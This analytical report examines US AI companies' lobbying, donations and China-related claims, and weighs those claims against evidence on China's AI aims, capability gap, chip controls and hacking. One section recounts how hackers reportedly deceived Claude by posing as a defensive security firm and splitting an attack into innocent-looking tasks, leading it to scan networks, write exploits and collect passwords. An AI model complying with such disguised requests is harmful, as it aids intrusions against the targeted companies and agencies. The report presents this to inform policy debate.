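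OpenAI's lobbying reports are less consistent with its public language. A third of the references to China in its March 2025 submission to the White House supported its proposals on export policy. But Axios doesn't list export controls among OpenAI's lobbying subjects for either of the first two quarters of 2026, while it lists copyright for both. Axios may have left out minor subjects, and OpenAI may have raised exports at other times. Still, this fits the earlier evidence that OpenAI cited China partly to support things it wanted anyway.

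Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. It alone now outspends Nvidia, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The dispute with the Pentagon affected what Anthropic lobbied about. In the first quarter it listed "acceptable use policy" and supply chain risk, the two subjects at the centre of the dispute.

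But the dispute explains only part of the increase. Anthropic's quarterly spending had already risen from $360,000 in early 2025 to $1.1 million by the end of the year, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It then reached $1.6 million in the quarter when the Pentagon designated the company. About 60% of the rise over those 12 months therefore came before the designation. Anthropic was also lobbying on export controls and the GAIN AI Act in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), so its interest in chips predates its need to look loyal.

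Lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia kept rising over the summer. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, puts their third-quarter total at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own reports add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have counted the fees of outside lobbying firms twice, by adding those firms' reports to company totals that already include the fees.

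Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal reports for lobbyists working on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles. Their study, *Generative Influence*, was done for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter regulation. They counted 3,570 such lobbyists in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 (11%) in 2022. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55, Google 45 and Nvidia 28.

The count includes anyone who reported one of these subjects even once, so many of the 3,570 work for hospitals, shops or banks and have little to do with frontier AI. It does show that officials hear mostly from companies and their trade associations, which accounted for 82% of the lobbying relationships that Tanglis and O'Grady found.

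Some of those associations say on their members' behalf that the US is in an AI race with China. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Google, promised at its launch in November 2025 to "fortify our nation's security in the AI race against China". Google had hardly mentioned China in its own submission to the White House that year.

### Gifts to the president

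Trump's 2025 inauguration fund raised a record $239 million. Transformer lists gifts of $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, and another from Sam Altman personally. These sums are tiny for the companies, since Nvidia now takes in $1 million of revenue about every 70 seconds.

Other payments were larger. In January 2025 Meta paid $25 million to settle a lawsuit that Trump had brought over the suspension of his accounts, with $22 million going towards his presidential library. That September Google's YouTube settled a similar case for $24.5 million, of which $22 million was to go to a fund for the new White House ballroom, according to the court filing. In October the White House listed Google, Meta and Microsoft as ballroom donors. The settlements ended real lawsuits, so they aren't simply gifts, but both companies paid a sitting president who could help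 or hurt them.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main political fund, in 2025. Elon Musk had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote, in the leaked message for which he later apologised, that the administration disliked his company partly because it had not donated to Trump.

These payments are weak evidence of the companies' positions on China. Nvidia's gift didn't stop Trump from banning its H20 sales three months after the inauguration. Brockman was one of Trump's biggest donors in the industry, but he was more cautious than Trump's officials about accusing Chinese developers of copying. The donors seem to have been paying for general goodwill, which can be useful in many ways. For example, Issue One reports that the White House intervened to spare Mark Zuckerberg and Google's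 Sundar Pichai from testifying to the Senate about child safety in July 2026.

### The campaign groups

AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups by late September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

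Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched the largest of these groups, Leading the Future, in August 2025. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two groups, one for California and one for state elections elsewhere. The American Edge Project, which Meta also funds, ran Facebook and television ads in 2025 warning of an AI race with China. The project's chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would help China "surge ahead".

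Most of this campaigning targeted American regulation. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", though the bill did not concern the military or trade with China. The people paying for these campaigns wanted less regulation at home and cited China as a patriotic reason for it.

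They used other arguments when those suited the voters better. Leading the Future spent heavily against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, because of the company's work for immigration enforcement. Talk of beating China would probably have persuaded fewer Democratic voters in Manhattan.

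Anthropic backed the other side, giving $40 million to Public First Action in two payments, the second in late July 2026, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). When Anthropic announced the first $20 million in February, it named chip export controls and transparency rules for AI developers among the policies the group would support. Early in the year the group also backed Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator who had sponsored a bill to keep advanced chips from China. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

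Both sides therefore claimed to be protecting America's lead over China, one by limiting regulation and the other by limiting chip sales. Anthropic's spending is better evidence of conviction than Leading the Future's, because the money helped candidates who might regulate Anthropic itself. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat quoted by Earle, makes the usual objection that regulation benefits a company when it "hinders your competitors".

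Bores lost his primary, although groups linked to Anthropic had spent about $10 million to help him. In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's analysis found that the industry's groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well, but that AI had probably decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Since Democrats did well almost everywhere, the results are weak evidence about whether either side's talk of China persuaded voters.

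### People who changed sides

Many people have moved between the AI industry and the government, under both Biden and Trump.

| Person | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Head of the National Security Agency until February 2024 | OpenAI's board, June 2024 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology adviser in Biden's White House, 2021–25 | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US AI Safety Institute, 2024–25 | Anthropic, 2025 |
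| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz until late 2024 | White House AI adviser, January 2025 |
| Michael Kratsios | Managing director at Scale AI | Head of the White House science office, March 2025 |
| Jacob Helberg | Adviser to Palantir's chief executive | Under secretary of state, October 2025 |
| Dina Powell McCormick | Deputy national security adviser, 2017–18 | President of Meta, January 2026 |
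| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic's board, February 2026 |

Some executives advised or worked for the government without leaving their companies. Musk led Trump's cost-cutting office from January to May 2025 while running SpaceX and xAI. In June 2025 the Army commissioned executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as reserve officers to advise it on technology. Issue One reports that Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang joined a White House advisory council in 2026.

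Anthropic's hiring of Chhabra is the best test of whether such hires shape a company's position on China. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces Biden's chip controls to a small group of officials, including Chhabra. He then joined the AI company that most wanted tighter restrictions. But in October 2024, while Chhabra was still at the White House, Amodei had already called for denying chips to rivals, so the hire cannot have created that position. Chhabra and Anthropic probably chose each other partly because they already agreed.

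Hiring affected Anthropic's relations with Trump's circle more visibly. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that the White House and its allies complained that the company employed too many "Biden-era liberals". Liddell's appointment to the board did not fix the problem, and two weeks after he joined, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

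### The September accord

TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg went to the White House on September 29, 2026. Their companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Of the seven companies, only Microsoft did not sign.

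Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trump had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. Republican senators had also blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills. The accord let Trump respond to public worry without a new law and let the companies show that they could regulate themselves. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

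Six companies that need very different things from Washington signed the same pledge on the same day. This suggests that they were responding to the president's invitation, and probably to the threat of legislation, more than to their individual licences or contracts. Signing also required little of them at first; Anthropic, for example, had already promised to admit outside evaluators. A company that refused would have looked bad by comparison.

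The accord did not make the companies agree. Anthropic and Nvidia still disagreed about chip sales as much as before. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in the month of the accord, and Anthropic delayed its next one two months later. Neither decision is consistent with an instruction to press ahead.

The accord may become more demanding. On December 3 Reuters reported that the White House had told the six companies to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The government also set a January 31, 2027, deadline for minimum standards on internal controls. Paying for an independent audit and accepting unwelcome findings would be much better evidence of a company's commitment than signing the accord.

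### Using the government's words

On the day of the signing, Trump also told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Researchers do not use that term for ordinary products, so a company that did would be conspicuously deferring to him. The order does not bind companies, and Huang did not use the term in his written testimony to the Senate in December, in which he said that America must win "the global AI competition". Trump had helped him get his job back only weeks earlier, so if executives chose their words out of gratitude or fear, Huang would probably have used the new term.

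Companies took up "Department of War" much more readily. Trump introduced it in September 2025 as a second name for the Defense Department, whose legal name only Congress can change. OpenAI used it in the title of its February 2026 post about its classified contract. Amodei also used it in the statement refusing Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's contract terms. Organisations usually call customers by the names they prefer, and doing so doesn't commit them to anything.

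## How well do company claims about China match independent evidence?

A company can profit from a claim about China and still be right. If chip controls slow Chinese developers, Anthropic doesn't need a special motive to believe that they do, although its commercial interest may explain why it raises the subject so often. Repeated mistakes are more revealing, because honest mistakes should sometimes help a company and sometimes hurt it. If a company's mistakes about China nearly always help its sales or its requests to Washington, it probably has a motive for making them.

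### Is China racing to build AGI?

In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project". OpenAI made a more careful claim in March 2025, telling the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". That date matches the target in China's 2017 AI plan, but aiming to lead in AI does not necessarily mean that China is trying to build AGI first.

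China's main AI policy is mostly about using the technology. In August 2025 the State Council (2025) told ministries and provinces to spread AI through nearly every industry over the following decade under its AI+ Initiative. The council wants the penetration rate of AI agents and new-generation smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). Gong Ke, a Chinese professor quoted in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, pointed out that AGI does not appear in the document.

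China's 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 was the first consequential national policy document to mention artificial general intelligence, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). It says only that China would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

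Johnson (2025) makes the best case that Americans underestimate Chinese ambitions, in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. He finds that the 2017 plan already listed research on the theory of general AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. Johnson argues that Beijing is pursuing both AGI and wide adoption. It wants adoption for economic growth and political support, and frontier research so that it controls the technology itself.

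Johnson is persuasive that Beijing wants to lead at the frontier of AI, but less persuasive that it is pursuing AGI. The AI+ Initiative never uses the term, so he infers the goal from its plans for agents and large models. Transformer notes that the Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", a much looser idea. One of Johnson's examples, a "general AI" contest in Inner Mongolia that attracted more than 120 companies, was for applications.

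Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. According to the economist Martin Chorzempa, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), DeepSeek and Moonshot also say they are aiming for AGI. Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for taking these aims so seriously. The companies have far less money than their American rivals. Transformer puts the total raised by Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, at about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Beijing also hasn't made a concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led AGI project would probably require.

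Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that AI is now the technology China's leaders care about most. But he thinks they value it mainly for what it can do for other industries, whereas Americans judge every development by whether it brings AGI closer. He also doubts that superintelligence would give a country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to subdue its rivals permanently. He says nuclear security specialists find it very hard to believe that AI could simply disable another country's nuclear forces.

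CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI that it is in Silicon Valley and might never become one. This middle position seems about right.

The strongest sign that the Party takes very powerful AI seriously came in November 2026 in Qiushi, its theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI with its own goals and even threaten human survival. The journal's website, 求是网, repeated the passage 11 days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). As recently as September, China had dismissed similar American warnings as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from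 China* (2026).

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called a Chinese journal essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The same post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay attacks unilateral export controls and proposes that countries begin by cooperating on subjects such as disaster relief and public health, but it does not call for slowing down. A government could publish all this whether or not it was racing, so the essay is weak evidence about China's aims, though it does weaken the claim that nobody in authority there has thought about superintelligence.

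OpenAI was therefore right that China wants to lead in AI, but there is no public evidence, from 2017 or since, of the crash programme Altman described.

### How far behind is China?

In November 2025 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said China was going to win the AI race, and within hours the company issued a correction saying China was just behind America. About a month earlier, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones.

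CAISI made a more precise estimate in May 2026. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), it put DeepSeek's new model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI borrowed its method from school testing, where examiners work out how able each pupil is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, its chance of solving the task is

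p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted each model's ability into a score. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The closest match to DeepSeek's model was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

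DeepSeek's own tests put the gap at only about two months. The estimates differ largely because they use different benchmarks, as some of CAISI's results show.

| Test | Available to developers? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly not | 79% | 46% |
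| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 44% |

DeepSeek's model nearly matches GPT-5.5 on the public tests but does much worse on tests that developers could not study in advance. Developers can also report only the benchmarks on which their models do well, while CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results.

CAISI isn't neutral. It belongs to the department that enforces chip controls, and Trump's AI Action Plan requires it to evaluate Chinese models, as NIST explained in the earlier report. The administration boasts of America's lead, so it would probably welcome a finding that the gap is large. But Lohn, who does not work for the government, gave Congress's China commission a similar estimate to CAISI's in April, saying that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind.

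The gap may have narrowed since. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could shrink to "weeks". The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the model fourth out of 189, according to *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026). *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model on one index, but still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another.

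Kimi K3 did far worse at hacking. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested it for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the task. All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models.

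"Just behind" fairly describes a gap of three to eight months. That gap doesn't support Huang's claim that China is "going to win", at least on the capability of the best models, because a country that stays eight months behind never overtakes. The claim is easier to defend if winning means getting the most people to use your technology. Lohn thinks China is actually competing for users, by offering free models that are good enough for many purposes, and American developers have already lost the lead in open models. American Affairs similarly argues that Americans are overconfident because they judge the contest by benchmarks and data centres instead of by what China is trying to achieve. Huang's wording went beyond the evidence in a way that suited Nvidia, because controls look pointless if China is winning anyway.

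### Do chip controls slow China down?

Anthropic has said so since at least March 2025. In September 2026, Dario Amodei predicted that tighter controls, among other measures, would widen America's lead significantly over three to five years. Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025.

Figures on chip supply support Anthropic, though they are patchy. BIS's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. BIS later approved sales of about 879,000 American chips to Chinese buyers in six months. That is more than four times Kessler's figure for a whole year, which suggests Huawei was far from meeting Chinese demand. But Kessler oversees the controls, and his estimate is now well over a year old. Smugglers have also brought in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, according to Lohn, so the shortage is smaller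 than the official figures imply.

Chinese developers have complained about the chip shortage themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had little reason to make American policy look effective, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Specialists on a panel described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *How China Builds AI Power* (2026) also thought the controls had imposed meaningful limits and helped preserve America's advantage at the frontier. But they said the controls had sped up Chinese investment in chip design, packaging and software that needs less computing power. In the weeks before Trump's May 2026 visit, Chinese companies had released several models that could compete near the frontier, despite the restrictions.

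Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited American chips. Chinese developers have less money than American ones, which could account for part of the gap, and the controls allowed sales of Nvidia's weaker chips for most of the period. Anthropic is probably right that controls slow China down, but Amodei's forecast of a significantly wider lead has yet to be confirmed. Huang is right that the controls did not stop China from building strong models, but "failure" is too strong a word if the aim was to delay them.

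### Do chip sales keep China dependent?

The panel's account supports part of Huang's case for selling to China, because the controls seem to have sped up the search for substitutes.

But Beijing wanted substitutes years before the controls. Johnson writes that Xi stressed control over key technologies at a Politburo session in 2018, four years before Washington restricted AI chip exports to all of China. In April 2025 Xi called for hardware and software that were "autonomous and controllable". Lohn thinks the Party has chosen to promote Chinese suppliers even if that means shortages for now, partly because it fears that Washington could cut off American ones in a crisis.

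Individual Chinese companies may not share Beijing's goal. Some still rely on American technology while others are moving quickly to replace it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Freer sales might therefore keep some of them on Nvidia's platform for longer. That delay would help Nvidia, but it would not make China dependent in the sense Huang suggests, because Beijing can overrule its companies, as it did over the H200. There is little evidence that more sales would have changed Beijing's goal.

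### Do Chinese state hackers use American models?

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which details the attacks that the company later mentioned in its S-1. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers, whose roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

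Anthropic said the hackers told Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also produced false results, such as passwords that did not work.

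Anthropic based this claim on its own records of how the accounts behaved. It didn't publish the technical traces, such as internet addresses or samples of malicious code, that security companies usually share so others can look for the same attackers. It also didn't explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese state.

Security researchers criticised both omissions. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that the hackers could have got so much more out of the model than everyone else does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that the government would regulate open models out of existence. Meta was a leading developer of open models, so he also had an interest in how they were regulated. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, believed the report and called for urgent regulation.

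In his testimony, Lohn accepted Anthropic's account but played down the danger. He said the hackers had used "the same boring old tools and techniques", and that AI's ability to keep trying different approaches was new. He called the wider risk that AI would boost Chinese hacking "more hypothetical than realized". The only source he gives for the attacks is Anthropic, so his testimony doesn't independently confirm its account. Transformer reports that his research centre has also received money from Open Philanthropy, which is close to Anthropic.

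There are still good reasons to think the attacks happened. Anthropic admitted that spies had tricked its product, which is embarrassing for a company that sells itself on safety. It described the attacks again in its S-1, where a false statement could expose it to lawsuits. Kimi K3 also scored poorly on hacking, so a Chinese group might have reason to prefer an American model. But outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the link to the Chinese state, and one campaign is weak evidence that China generally relies on American AI for its attacks.

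### The claims side by side

Huang's least accurate claims all support selling more chips to China. Anthropic's claims fit the evidence better, but they also suit its business, and its claim about hacking is the hardest to check.

| Claim | Speaker | Interest served | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has a crash programme to build AGI | Altman, 2017 | Government funding for OpenAI | Poor: no public sign of one |
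| China is determined to overtake the US in AI by 2030 | OpenAI, March 2025 | Copyright exceptions, data centres, lighter regulation | Good on the wish to lead; says little about AGI |
| China is going to win the AI race | Huang, November 2025 | Looser export controls | Poor on the best models; uncertain on worldwide use |
| China is just behind | Nvidia, November 2025 | Looser export controls and good relations with the White House | Good: roughly three to eight months, depending on the test |
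| Chip controls have failed | Huang, May 2025 | Sales to China | Mixed: China built strong models but lacks computing power |
| Tighter controls will widen America's lead | Amodei, September 2026 | Weaker Chinese competitors | Probably right that controls slow China; size of the effect unknown |
| Chip sales keep China dependent | Huang, 2025–26 | Sales to China | Weak: Beijing has sought self-reliance since at least 2018 |
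| Chinese state hackers used Claude | Anthropic, November 2025 | Support for a hard line on China, at some cost in embarrassment | Plausible, but the state link rests on Anthropic's word |
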